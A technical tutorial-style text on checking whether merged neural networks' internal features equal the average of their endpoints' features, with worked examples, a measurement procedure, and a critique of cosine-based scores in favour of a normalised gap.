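The output of an L-layer network without activation functions is a polynomial of degree L in the weights. Each output score is therefore a polynomial in α of degree at most L along the line between two endpoints. Output averaging requires the terms from α² to α^L to cancel for every score and every input.

A chain with one weight per layer illustrates how strong this claim is. Let every weight be 1.2 in A and 1 in B, and let the input be 1.

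| Layers | Output of A | Output of B | Average | Merged, α = ½ | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 6.19 | 1 | 3.60 | 2.59 | 19% |
| 20 | 38.3 | 1 | 19.7 | 6.73 | 35% |

The rows differ only in depth, with the same difference per layer. The chain is an unfavourable case because all the differences push the output the same way, whereas in a real network many of them could cancel. But anyone who expects averaging in a deep network has to explain why the differences would cancel.

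Depth also affects how many values of α one has to check. Without activation functions, the gap is a polynomial in α of degree at most L, so it has at most L zeros unless it is zero everywhere. It is always zero at α = 0 and α = 1, so exact agreement at L − 1 values strictly between them guarantees agreement at all values. Checking the midpoint is therefore enough for two layers, but not for three. For example, if every weight in a three-layer chain is 1 in A and −1 in B, the merged output is (2α − 1)³ and the average is 2α − 1. Both are zero at the midpoint, but at α = ¾ they are 0.125 and 0.5.

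Switching units add their own errors, and errors from lower layers carry upwards because "each merged layer changes the input of the next layer" (*CrossMean*, 2026).

There is some evidence that whole networks are harder to average than their parts. *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) found that, in fine-tuned language models, the relationship between changes in weights and changes in features was not linear enough across a whole model to be a basis for merging. It was close to linear within single attention heads (the units that draw information from other positions in the text). A shared pretrained starting point therefore does not guarantee that averaging will work.

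### Equal functions can have different weights

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different function, even when the networks have only one input, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases.

In A, the hidden weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, −1). When x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero. When x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs −x, which its output weight of −1 turns back into x. So A computes y = x. B has the same two units in the opposite order, with hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), so it also computes y = x. All four averaged weights are zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

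At other values of α, the merged network computes (2α − 1)²x, while the averaged output is always x. For x = 1, the hidden features are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. Their average is (½, ½), but the merged network's hidden features at α = ½ are (0, 0). Every claim in the first table fails for this pair of networks.

The same reordering is possible in any hidden layer, and it never changes the network's function. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits, and nothing in training favors one over another. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes symmetry as a major practical barrier to linear mode connectivity because networks that work alike can have weights that look unrelated.

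Reordering B's units before averaging fixes this. One common method picks the order that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's, and another picks the order that brings B's features as close as possible to A's. In the small example, swapping B's units back makes B identical to A, so their average is also A. *BUMP* calls reordered pairs "aligned" and the others "naïve".

The example shows that feature averaging cannot follow from the endpoints' functions alone, but badly ordered networks can still merge well. When Ito and colleagues randomly shuffled the units of their very wide networks before averaging the weights, the merged networks remained accurate.

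### Fifteen million equations

Layerwise claims cover every unit, layer, input and value of α. In one 2023 experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For 10,000 test images, a layerwise claim about these networks amounts to 3 × 512 × 10,000 = 15.36 million equations for each α, not counting the output scores. With 784 inputs and ten outputs, each network has 932,362 weights. If we fix A and look for a B that averages with it, we have more than sixteen equations for each unknown weight in B.

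Such a system would normally have no solution, but the count doesn't prove that this one has none, because the equations are far from independent. Two images of the same digit can produce similar features, and so nearly the same equations. In the first hidden layer, the pre-activations always average exactly, so a unit that is off for an image at both endpoints is also off in the merged network and satisfies its equation. The system also has a large family of exact solutions. If B differs from A only in the output layer, the hidden features are the same in A, B and the merged network, so all 15.36 million equations hold whatever values B's 5,130 output-layer weights take.

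Lanzillotta and Hofmann studied a similar case, with more equations than weights. In their digit classifier, keeping ten scores fixed on each of 10,000 images imposes 100,000 conditions, and the second hidden layer has only 16,512 weights. Yet after 500 passes through the training data, those weights could still move in between 9,583 and 10,936 independent directions without changing any score, provided no unit switched on or off. These conditions require constant outputs rather than averaged features, but the result shows that counting equations can greatly overstate how constrained a trained network is.

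The count indicates how broad the claim is. Agreement in one layer, on a few images, at α = ½ is a much smaller result than agreement in every layer, on every image, at every α.

### Three trivial explanations

Merged and averaged features can also agree for reasons that have little to do with averaging. The endpoints may have nearly the same features or nearly the same weights, or the score may be insensitive to the difference between merged and averaged features.

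If an image produces nearly the same features in A, B and the merged network, any mixture of them will match any other. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues also computed the cosine between A's features and B's in both 2023 and 2024. It was clearly below 1, while the cosine between the merged and averaged features was close to 1. But this comparison is lenient. If A's and B's features have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.9, their average has a cosine of about 0.975 with each of them. "1 minus the cosine" is then 0.1 between A and B, but only 0.025 between the average and a merged network that copied B without averaging anything. To exclude this explanation, the merged features have to be much closer to the average than either endpoint is. The normalised gap tests this directly, since a copy of B scores 50% at the midpoint.

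Small weight differences are harder to exclude as an explanation. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so if the endpoints were close together, averaging would follow from calculus and would not be special to trained networks. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023 that their endpoints' weights often differed significantly. But distance alone is a poor guide to whether a straight-line approximation will hold. Hidekel and Raviv could predict how a fine-tuned classifier's outputs would respond to another task's vector from the derivative at the fine-tuned weights, but not from the derivative at the pretrained weights. Distance was not the reason, because a derivative taken just as far from the fine-tuned weights in a random direction worked almost as well as the one at the fine-tuned weights (a cosine of 0.945 with the actual change, against 0.949). The predicted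 response turned by 45 degrees within the first twenty or so steps of fine-tuning.

Better evidence would be a pair whose features average even though the network is strongly nonlinear nearby. The nonlinearity has to be in a direction other than the line between the endpoints, because curvature along that line would be a failure of averaging. Hidekel and Raviv's result at the pretrained weights is evidence of this kind. So is an earlier finding, which Zhou and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper, that fine-tuned networks performed worse when replaced with their first-order approximations around the pretrained weights. If those approximations had been accurate, averaging would have followed. The 2024 experiments and Hidekel and Raviv's both included image transformers of the same size, fine-tuned in similar ways, so it is reasonable to combine the findings, although nobody has shown both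 on the same pair. They count against the idea that the networks are linear around the pretrained weights, but the features might still curve too little over the distance between the endpoints to produce a large gap.

Cosine can also be high when averaging fails. Ito and colleagues proved that two independent random vectors with many normally distributed entries nearly satisfy the ReLU condition when it is scored by cosine. Applying the ReLU before or after averaging them gives results with a cosine of about 0.93. This would look impressive even compared with the cosine between the two vectors after the ReLU, which is only 0.32. Yet the normalised gap is about 26%, roughly half of what using either endpoint as the estimate would give.

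As a control, Zhou and colleagues scored independently trained networks in the same way in 2023. "1 minus the cosine" was far larger for these networks than for linearly connected pairs, so the connected pairs' high cosines were not just a product of high dimension. Cosines don't measure length, which the same group checked in 2024 by projecting the merged features onto the averaged ones and dividing by the length of the averaged features. The ratios were close to 1. *SyMerge* (2024) found high cosines between merged and averaged outputs for one image task paired with seven others, at values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, but those cosines would be just as high if the merged outputs had only a quarter of the right length.

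## Choosing the networks, inputs and layers

Comparing merged and averaged features means running one set of inputs through three networks: A, B and their merge. In outline:

```
load A and B              # same architecture, 32-bit numbers, dropout off
for α in 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1:
    M = copy of A
    for each weight w:
        M.w = α * A.w + (1 - α) * B.w
    if M stores batch statistics and 0 < α < 1:
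        recompute them on training inputs
    for each held-out set (task A, task B):
        for each input x and each layer:
            hA, hB, hM = the layer's features for x in A, B and M
            gap = hM - (α * hA + (1 - α) * hB)
            save length(gap) and length(hA - hB)
summarise by set, layer and α, then pool the sets
```

The loop computes the gap for each input before summarising, because gaps on different inputs can cancel. If a unit is 0.1 too high on one image and 0.1 too low on another, averaging its values over the two images first would give a gap of zero.

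We can test the code against some answers we know in advance. The gap must be zero at α = 0 and α = 1. At every α, the first layer's pre-activations must equal the weighted average of those at the two endpoints, apart from rounding. At the midpoint, the eight-weight network should give a normalised gap of 4% on the image (2, 1) and 51% on (1, 1).

### Pairs of networks

Most merging starts from two fine-tunes of one pretrained network, and published checkpoints let researchers test such pairs without training new networks. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reused eight fine-tuned image transformers, which gave them 28 pairs. Each network appears in seven of those pairs, so finding the same result in all 28 is weaker evidence than finding it in 28 separately trained pairs.

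A result for one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) interpolates between adapters trained on English and adapters trained on a second language. Performance between the two held up for language inference and question answering but broke down for maths.

Many merging recipes add a fixed share of each task vector, as in θ₀ + 0.4τ_A + 0.4τ_B. This network is the midpoint between θ₀ + 0.8τ_A and θ₀ + 0.8τ_B. It does not lie between A and B themselves, because the shares add up to 0.8 instead of 1. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested such merges using the networks with doubled shares as endpoints.

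A second option is to train one network briefly, copy it, and finish training the copies separately on the same task. In 2023 experiments, Zhou and colleagues split two kinds of image classifier after 5 of 160 passes through the data, and a third after 14 of 90. After the split, the copies' training differed only in the order of the examples and in random changes to the images, such as crops and flips. Because the copies share a task, their output scores are comparable too. The experimenter can vary the time of the split to see how much shared training is necessary for the agreement.

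Two networks trained independently from different random weights serve as a negative control. If they score almost as well as the pair of interest, the score is too lenient or the code has a bug. For fine-tuned endpoints, a matching control needs two separate pretraining runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. A control that needs less compute is to shuffle B's hidden units along with their connections, which breaks their correspondence with A's units. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a residual network, every layer that feeds the same residual stream needs the same shuffle. The shuffle should leave B's outputs unchanged.

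The endpoints can also be a pretrained network and one of its own fine-tunes. The line is then θ₀ + ατ, and the experiment tests whether the features change steadily as α increases. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) interpolated between a language model and a version fine-tuned to identify animals from recordings. When asked for an animal's common and scientific names together, the fine-tuned model was right 6% of the time on one dataset, while the merged model was right 45% of the time at α ≈ 0.7. This improvement doesn't show whether the features averaged, because averaging two networks' scores can also correct mistakes that both networks make.

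A study of two fine-tunes, A and B, should test them against each other, even if it has already tested each against the pretrained network. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that if A averages with C, and C with B, then A averages with B. This may hold approximately for real networks, but the earlier product of two weights is a counterexample to the exact rule, with the pretrained network as C. There, A raised only the first weight and B only the second. The product changes linearly from the pretrained network to either fine-tune, because only one weight changes, but between A and B it rises above the straight line connecting its values at the two ends.

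### Inputs from both tasks

The inputs should be held-out data from both tasks, since the gap depends on the input and each network has trained on only one task. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues pooled the two test sets for each pair. Pooling can hide a large gap on the smaller set. If the mean normalised gap is 5% on 9,000 inputs from task A and 40% on 1,000 from task B, the pooled mean is 8.5%. Reporting the mean for each task alongside the pooled mean avoids this problem.

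The comparison doesn't use labels, so any input the networks accept can be used, including data from neither task. All three networks must receive exactly the same numbers, so a random crop can't be redrawn for each run. With language models, the text has to be fixed in advance, because if each model generates its own continuation, their inputs will differ as soon as their outputs do.

### Layers and positions

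Layerwise linear feature connectivity and cross-task linearity are both defined on features after the activation function, so a test of either claim has to include those features. Recording the pre-activations as well helps locate the source of a gap. A gap in the pre-activations comes from earlier layers or from the cross term, while any further error after a ReLU comes from units that switch between active and inactive.

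A transformer has a feature vector for every position in its input, so researchers have to choose how to combine them. Zhou and colleagues joined the vectors of all positions into one long vector for image transformers, and averaged the encoder's vectors over the positions for a text model. Averaging lets errors at different positions cancel. Joining prevents that, but the other positions can still obscure an important one.

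An image transformer that cuts a 224-pixel-wide square image into 32-pixel squares has 49 patch positions and one extra position, the class token, which the classifier reads. Suppose the normalised gap is 40% at the class token and 5% at every patch, and the distance between the endpoints is the same at every position. The vector that joins all 50 positions then has a gap of only 7.5%. The class token and the patches also change at different depths. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that the class token changes little in the first few layers and rapidly in later ones, while the patches do the opposite. So the class token needs its own row in the results, as does the last position in a language model that predicts the next word from it.

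### The residual stream can hide a late failure

In a residual network, which includes nearly all transformers, a block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream:

stream after the block = stream before the block + block's output.

The stream includes the outputs of all earlier blocks, so a late block can fail badly without much effect on the stream's score. In the example below, the output of each earlier block in the merged network is exactly the average of A's and B's, but the late block's output is the same as B's.

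| | Carried forward | Late block's output | Stream after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (10, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 4, 1, 0) |
| Network B | (10, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (10, 0, 0, 1) |
| Averaged features | (10, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, ½, ½) | (10, 2, ½, ½) |
| Merged network | (10, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (10, 2, 0, 1) |
| Normalised gap | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| Cosine of merged and averaged | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |

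The two scores improve for different reasons. The cosine is high mainly because all the networks share a value of 10. If that value were 100, the cosine would be above 0.9999, but the normalised gap would still be 17%, because a shared value cancels from both the gap and the endpoint distance. The normalised gap falls because the endpoints already differed by 4 before the late block, and that difference averaged correctly.

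This problem arises in real networks because the stream is much longer than each block's output. *Deja Vu* (2023) compared the stream before and after each block in OPT language models and found a cosine close to 1, even though the cosine between the stream and the block's output was close to 0. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that the stream is expected to grow with depth, which makes it harder for later layers to change its direction. *Transforming Rank* (2026) gives an analysis in which a block's output shrinks relative to the stream roughly as one over the square root of depth, so the 64th block's relative contribution would be about an eighth of the first's. Architectures that rescale the stream after every addition avoid this decline.

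The remedy is to record each block's output before it is added to the residual stream, as well as the stream itself. In a transformer, that means two outputs per layer, one from attention and one from the feed-forward part. If the score is a cosine, subtracting each layer's average vector over the dataset also helps. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) does this when comparing neighbouring layers. The same average vector must be subtracted from both sides of the comparison.

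A merged block's output can still contain errors from earlier layers, because its input is the merged network's stream. To test the block alone, we can feed it the average of A's and B's streams, so that any gap in its output arises inside the block.

### Values of α

Both studies by Zhou and colleagues used α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which is a sensible minimum. Testing only the midpoint can miss failures, as it did for the three-layer chain with weights of 1 and −1. It also misses a common coding error. Papers differ on which endpoint corresponds to α = 1, and code that mixes the two conventions could compare a merge that is a quarter A with an average that is three-quarters A. This error has no effect at the midpoint, but at α = 0.25 it would produce a normalised gap of 50% even for a pair that averages perfectly.

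Switching units are another reason to measure at values of α other than the midpoint. If a unit's pre-activation is a > 0 in A and b < 0 in B, the shortfall is largest where αa = (1−α)|b|, at α = |b| / (a + |b|). With a = 0.9 and b = −0.1, the shortfall peaks at 0.09 when α = 0.1, compared with 0.075 at α = 0.25 and 0.05 at the midpoint. A finer grid of α values takes little extra compute, because A and B need to run only once and each further α adds one run of a merged network.

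### Output heads

Networks fine-tuned on different tasks often have different output heads, the final layers that turn features into scores. A head for ten digits and a head for 43 traffic signs have different shapes, so they can't be averaged, and the comparison has to stop at the last layer the networks share. Heads of the same shape are easier to get wrong because the code will average them without raising an error. If the first score means "bed" in one network and "bowl" in the other, the two sides of the averaging equation can still be compared, but the merged score has no useful meaning. To measure the merged network's accuracy, one can leave both heads out of the merge and attach each in turn to the merged layers.

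### Stored normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each unit's values and divides by a standard deviation. During training, the layer computes these from the current batch and also keeps running estimates, which it uses after training. The estimates describe the network that produced them, so averaging those of A and B does not generally give the right values for the merged network. For example, if a first-layer unit has a variance of 1 in both endpoints and its values there have a correlation of 0.4, its variance at the midpoint is 0.7, but the averaged estimate is 1. Jordan and colleagues found that a correlation of 0.4 is typical of independently trained networks with matched units.

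Averaging the stored statistics also stops the normalised values from changing linearly between the networks. Suppose a unit's stored variance is 1 in A and 4 in B, so the layer multiplies by 1 in A and by ½ in B. Linear change would give a multiplier of 0.75 at the midpoint, but the averaged variance is 2.5, which gives 1/√2.5 ≈ 0.63. The check on first-layer pre-activations must therefore use values from before the normalisation.

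The usual fix is to recompute the statistics after averaging the weights. *Vanishing Feature* (2024) describes resetting the running statistics to zero, then passing training data through the merged network to re-estimate them while the weights stay fixed. Jordan and colleagues found that about 5,000 examples were enough for a similar correction.

When the tasks differ, the choice of examples used to compute the statistics matters. *Training-Free Model Merging for Multi-target Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that either network's statistics are a fair estimate for both when the two trained on random parts of one dataset, but not when they trained on different domains. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) recomputes the statistics on one task's training data at a time, which suits each task but produces a different merged network for each. Using an equal mixture of both tasks' training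 data gives a single network that can be scored on both test sets.

Recomputing the statistics also changes the claim being tested, because the merged network then depends on a sample of data as well as on the averaged weights. A study should report results with and without recomputation. Recomputing A's and B's statistics on the same sample shows how much of the change comes from the sample alone.

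Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, calculates its statistics separately for each input, so there are no stored statistics to recompute after interpolation. Jordan and colleagues interpolated between independently trained ResNet20s with matched units. Before any correction, accuracy at the midpoint was 34.7% with batch normalisation and 88.4% with layer normalisation.

### Dropout and rounding

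Dropout sets a random fraction of the features to zero during training and scales up the rest. If it stays on during the comparison, two runs of the same network on the same input give different features. At a dropout rate p, the typical distance between two runs, just after the dropout layer, is √(2p/(1−p)) times the length of the feature vector. For p = 0.1 that is 47% of the length, enough to hide most differences between networks. Running A twice on the same input reveals the mistake if the difference isn't zero.

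Low-precision numbers cause subtler errors. Many large models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. If a weight is 1 in A and 1.0078125 in B, the format can't represent the midpoint, so the average rounds to 1 and the merged network has the same weight as A. Rounding also affects features. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 values are 0.5 apart, so a difference of 0.2 can disappear. Converting both endpoints to 32-bit numbers before averaging, and running all three networks at that precision, avoids both problems but uses more memory.

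### Low-rank adapters

Averaging the two thin matrices (the factors) of low-rank adapters separately creates the mismatched pairs described earlier. In the smallest case, each factor is a single column or row:

A: column (1, 0) times row (1, 0) = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

B: column (0, 1) times row (0, 1) = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

The average of the two products is [[½, 0], [0, ½]]. Averaging the factors first gives the column (½, ½) and the row (½, ½), whose product is [[¼, ¼], [¼, ¼]]. Each task's own change then has half the intended strength, and the two off-diagonal entries, which neither adapter changed, become ¼.

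At other values of α, the formula in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) weights A's product by α², B's by (1−α)², and each of the two mixed products by α(1−α). At α = ¼, these weights are 1/16, 9/16 and 3/16. The intended weights are 1/4 for A's product, 3/4 for B's and 0 for the mixed products.

The result also depends on which factors each adapter uses to form its product. Flipping the signs of both of A's factors leaves its product unchanged. But averaging the flipped factors with the originals gives zero, so merging the network with an equivalent copy of itself this way would erase the fine-tuning. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) warns of similar cancellation between independently trained adapters and rotates their factors into alignment before averaging.

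The simplest way to compare features is to add each adapter's product, including any scaling constant, to the pretrained weights and then average the full matrices. If the full matrices take too much memory, the two adapters can be placed side by side in one of twice the rank, with their products weighted by α and 1−α, which gives exactly the same network. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) also gets an exact average by averaging the factors and adding the leftover error to the frozen pretrained weights. Compressing the average back to the original rank, a baseline in *Latent Merger* (2026), is usually inexact. In the example above, a rank-one adapter can hold only one of the average's two equally large parts.

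If one endpoint is the pretrained network, there is only one product to scale, and Marincione and colleagues show that interpolating the weights is the same as multiplying that product by α. Only one of its two factors should be multiplied by α, because multiplying both would scale the weight change by α², and the midpoint (α = 0.5) would include only a quarter of that change.

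## Scoring the agreement

At each layer, an input produces a feature vector in A, in B and in the merged network, and averaging the vectors from A and B gives a fourth. A score must reduce these four vectors to a number that distinguishes real averaging from results that only resemble it, but the scores in common use don't always detect a complete failure.

### The published scores and the normalised gap

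Write h_A, h_B and h_M for the features of A, B and the merged network on one input, and h̄ for the averaged features αh_A + (1−α)h_B. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues scored the agreement with the cosine between the merged and the averaged features:

cosine = (h_M · h̄) / (‖h_M‖ ‖h̄‖)

The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and summing the products, and the double bars mean length. Zhou and colleagues compared this cosine with their baseline, the cosine between h_A and h_B, and plotted 1 minus each cosine, averaged over the test inputs.

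A cosine ignores length, so Zhou and colleagues added a projection coefficient in 2024:

coefficient = ‖h_M‖ × cosine / ‖h̄‖

The numerator is the component of the merged features in the direction of the averaged features. A coefficient of 1 means that this component is as long as the averaged features. Checking the coefficient is useful because, in the very wide fully connected networks that Ito and colleagues merged, the features shrank with depth while the cosine stayed high.

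The normalised gap is not one of the published scores, but it follows directly from the averaging equation:

normalised gap = ‖h_M − h̄‖ / ‖h_A − h_B‖

A merged network with the same features as B would score exactly α, because h̄ − h_B = α(h_A − h_B). At the midpoint, this score is 50%.

These are the scores at α = ½ for the hand-worked network with eight weights:

| Image | Cosine | Coefficient | Baseline cosine | Normalised gap |
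|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 4% |
| (1, 1) | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 51% |

The first three columns barely show that the merge worked on one image and failed on the other. On (1, 1), the sum unit dominates both the merged and the averaged features, and its value is the same in A and B. A and B differ only in the much smaller difference unit, which accounts for most of the error.

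An exact formula connects the scores. Split the gap into a part along h̄ and a part at right angles to it. With c for the coefficient and ψ for the angle between merged and averaged features, Pythagoras' theorem gives

normalised gap = (‖h̄‖ / ‖h_A − h_B‖) × √((1 − c)² + c² tan²ψ).

The square root is the error as a fraction of the whole feature vector's length, which is also the scale of the cosine and the coefficient. On (1, 1) it is 0.042. But the whole vector is 12.2 times as long as the difference between the endpoints, so the error is 12.2 × 0.042 = 0.51 times the length of that difference.

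The formula also helps interpret published results. If the endpoints' features have equal lengths and an angle φ between them, the first factor at the midpoint is 1 / (2 tan(φ/2)). If a paper then reports a cosine of 0.99, a coefficient of 0.97 and a baseline of 0.8 for some input, the normalised gap is about 21%, which is much weaker agreement than the cosine alone would suggest.

### The quarter rule

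On (1, 1), "1 minus the cosine" is 0.0008 for the merged features and 0.0033 for the baseline. This fourfold difference doesn't show that the features are averaged, because a copy of one endpoint would also score about four times lower than the baseline, as in the earlier example with 0.025 and 0.1.

To see why, suppose again that h_A and h_B have equal lengths and form a small angle φ. Their average is at an angle of φ/2 from each. For small φ, the baseline, 1 − cos φ, is about φ²/2. A merged network that copied B would score about (φ/2)²/2 = φ²/8, a quarter of the baseline. Its coefficient would be exactly 1, because the perpendicular from h_B to the direction of the average meets that direction at the average. Both published scores would look good even though the merged network had not averaged the features.

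If the merged features have the right length, dividing their "1 minus the cosine" by the baseline's gives roughly the square of the normalised gap. A value ten times smaller than the baseline's therefore corresponds to a gap of about 32%, and a gap of 10% requires a value a hundred times smaller.

The comparison is even more lenient away from the midpoint. A copy of B scores about α² times the baseline, which is a sixteenth at α = ¼. A difference in length between the two sets of features also makes it more lenient. If A's features are three times as long as B's, the average at the midpoint points much closer to A, and a copy of A would score a sixteenth of the baseline.

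A cosine is harder to interpret without a baseline. *SyMerge* presents midpoint cosines between 0.87 and 0.97 as confirmation of cross-task linearity. If the two endpoints' features have equal length and a baseline cosine of b with each other, a copy of either endpoint scores √((1 + b)/2). That score would be 0.87 if b were 0.51, and 0.97 if b were 0.88. These networks may well have averaged their endpoints' features, but the cosines alone can't establish it. The cosines at α = 0.1, all 0.99 or 1.00, are even less informative. Copying the nearer endpoint would score 0.994 even if the endpoints' features were at right angles.

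For merges of several networks fine-tuned on the same task, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a better baseline, the average cosine between the merged features and each network's own features. With two networks, a copy of B would score half of this baseline instead of a quarter. A stricter baseline is the cosine between the averaged features and those of the nearer endpoint, which a copy of that endpoint could match but not exceed.

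The published measure most similar to the normalised gap is the Non-linearity Score in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, which also divides by the distance between the endpoints' features. For every pair of points α and β on the line from a pretrained network to one of its fine-tunes, it divides the distance between their features by the distance between the endpoints' features, subtracts |α − β|, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares.

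The Non-linearity Score is zero only if the features move in a straight line at an even pace, but small values are hard to judge. A sideways bend changes the distances between points only slightly, and squaring makes the change smaller still. For example, if the features follow a parabola whose midpoint is half the endpoint distance from the straight line, the normalised gap there is 50%, but the score is only about 0.006. The near-zero scores of single modules therefore support the paper's finding that modules are more linear than whole models, but don't establish how linear they are.

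### What unrelated networks score

A ReLU layer also raises cosines, because its outputs are never negative, so the cosine between two of them can't be below zero.

The chance level of 0.93 that Ito and colleagues proved for unrelated vectors follows from a short calculation. Let u and v be the pre-activations of A and B, with every entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the merged network's pre-activations are exactly (u + v)/2. The factor of ½ doesn't affect a cosine, so the comparison is between ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(u) + ReLU(v). As the number of units grows, their cosine tends to

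(3/4 + 1/π) / √(1 + 1/π) ≈ 0.93.

With many units, each sum in the cosine approaches the number of units times the expected value for a single unit. Three expected values are enough:

- For ReLU(u + v)², the sum u + v has variance 2 and is positive half the time, which gives 1.
- For (ReLU(u) + ReLU(v))², each of the two squares contributes ½. The mean of ReLU(u) is 1/√(2π), so the cross product contributes 2 × 1/(2π) = 1/π. The total is 1 + 1/π.
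- For the product of the two expressions, it helps to sort the units by sign. Units that are positive in both networks contribute ½ + 1/π, and units that are negative in both contribute nothing. If the signs differ, the product is above zero only when the positive value is the larger one, and each of the two ways this can happen contributes ⅛. The total is 3/4 + 1/π.

Dividing the third value by the square root of the product of the first two gives 0.93.

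A midpoint cosine of 0.95 after a ReLU is weak evidence of agreement, because unrelated random vectors already give 0.93. At α = ¼ the chance level is 0.97, so a cosine of 0.95 there would be worse than chance. The coefficient is more informative at the midpoint, where it is only 0.81 for the random vectors because of the units that switch.

The figure of 0.93 depends on the assumption that the pre-activations average exactly, which algebra guarantees only in the first layer. Two independently trained networks can reach such a value there without being similar, but they may score much lower in deeper layers. Real pre-activations are also not exactly normally distributed. Ito and colleagues used the figure as a rough threshold. Their wide networks scored above it, so they concluded that high dimension alone could not explain how closely the ReLU outputs averaged, and looked for a further cause.

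The calculated chance level also doesn't apply directly to features that have not just passed through a ReLU, such as a transformer's residual stream or the encoder outputs in *SyMerge*. For those, the chance level can be measured using the control pairs described earlier.

### Components that every input shares

In many networks, the features of all inputs share a large component. If each feature vector is the same long vector m plus a short vector of its own, any two of them have a high cosine similarity, whatever their short vectors are. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth even though they are far apart.

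A study of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into more interpretable parts, measured the effect on clusters of activations. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the average cosine between two cluster centres was 0.362. Subtracting the mean activation from every vector, a step known as centring, reduced it to 0.002. In the image model DINOv2, centring reduced it from 0.298 to −0.001.

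The shared part can be larger than this. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the vectors of each token type (a word or piece of a word) and measures how far these averages lie from their common mean. In the last layer of GPT-2, the typical distance is 0.3 times the length of the mean. If two token types' differences from the mean were at right angles to each other and to the mean, their average vectors would have a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.92. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, the distance is around 0.8 times the mean's length, and the same calculation gives 0.61.

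A few very large entries can have an even stronger effect. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes entries hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, which occur at a single token position and hardly change from one input to the next. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If one entry is 8,000 in both the merged and the averaged features, and the rest of each vector has length 100, the cosine is above 0.9998 even if the remaining parts are at right angles.

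Such entries usually occur in the first token. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that in most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. In early tests for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging over all positions gave cosines of about 1.000 for random pairs of words because a single early token dominated the average, so the researchers then left out the first position. Image models have the same problem. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) traces the high cosines between outlier tokens of different images to large values in the same few channels.

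Centring removes much of this inflation, but the mean has to come from the right positions. If an entry is 8,000 at the first of 100 positions and zero at the others, its mean over all positions is 80, and subtracting that leaves 7,920 at the first position and −80 at each of the other 99. It is safer to score the first position separately and leave it out of the mean.

The mean also depends on the kind of input. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, compared mean vectors in the language model Phi-2. The cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.98 between the means of two prose samples, but only 0.76 to 0.84 between the means of prose and computer code. When the endpoints are fine-tuned on two very different tasks, each task's inputs therefore need their own mean.

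Centring the merged features with their own mean, instead of the mean of the averaged features, removes from the score any error that is the same for every input. Such an error can be serious, because the mean affects how the network behaves. Tuomi found that it makes up between 0.33 and 0.44 of the length of Phi-2's residual stream and helps to keep the feed-forward units switched off. Removing the mean's direction from the stream at one layer increased the share of strongly active units about ninefold, while removing an equal amount along a random direction had little effect. So a study should report cosines both with and without centring.

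Centring doesn't remove what A and B have in common on a particular input, such as features that both inherited from pretraining. *Leveraging Submodule Linearity* therefore subtracts the pretrained network's features for the same input, so that the cosine compares changes in features. On the image (1, 1), the pretrained features of the hand-worked network are (2, 0). Subtracting them lowers the cosine from 0.999 to 0.975, the coefficient from 0.99 to 0.91 and the baseline from 0.997 to 0.91, which makes the failure easier to see.

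The normalised gap stays at 51%, because a vector subtracted from all three networks' features cancels. This score therefore needs no centring.

### What to report

A useful report gives the normalised gap, the cosine, the coefficient and the baseline cosine for every layer and every α, separately for each task's inputs. It also gives the same scores for a control pair. The normalised gap shows whether the features averaged, while the other three help to explain a failure and allow comparison with earlier work. These reference values show what a merged network can score without averaging properly:

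| | α = ½ | α = ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the nearer endpoint: normalised gap | 50% | 25% |
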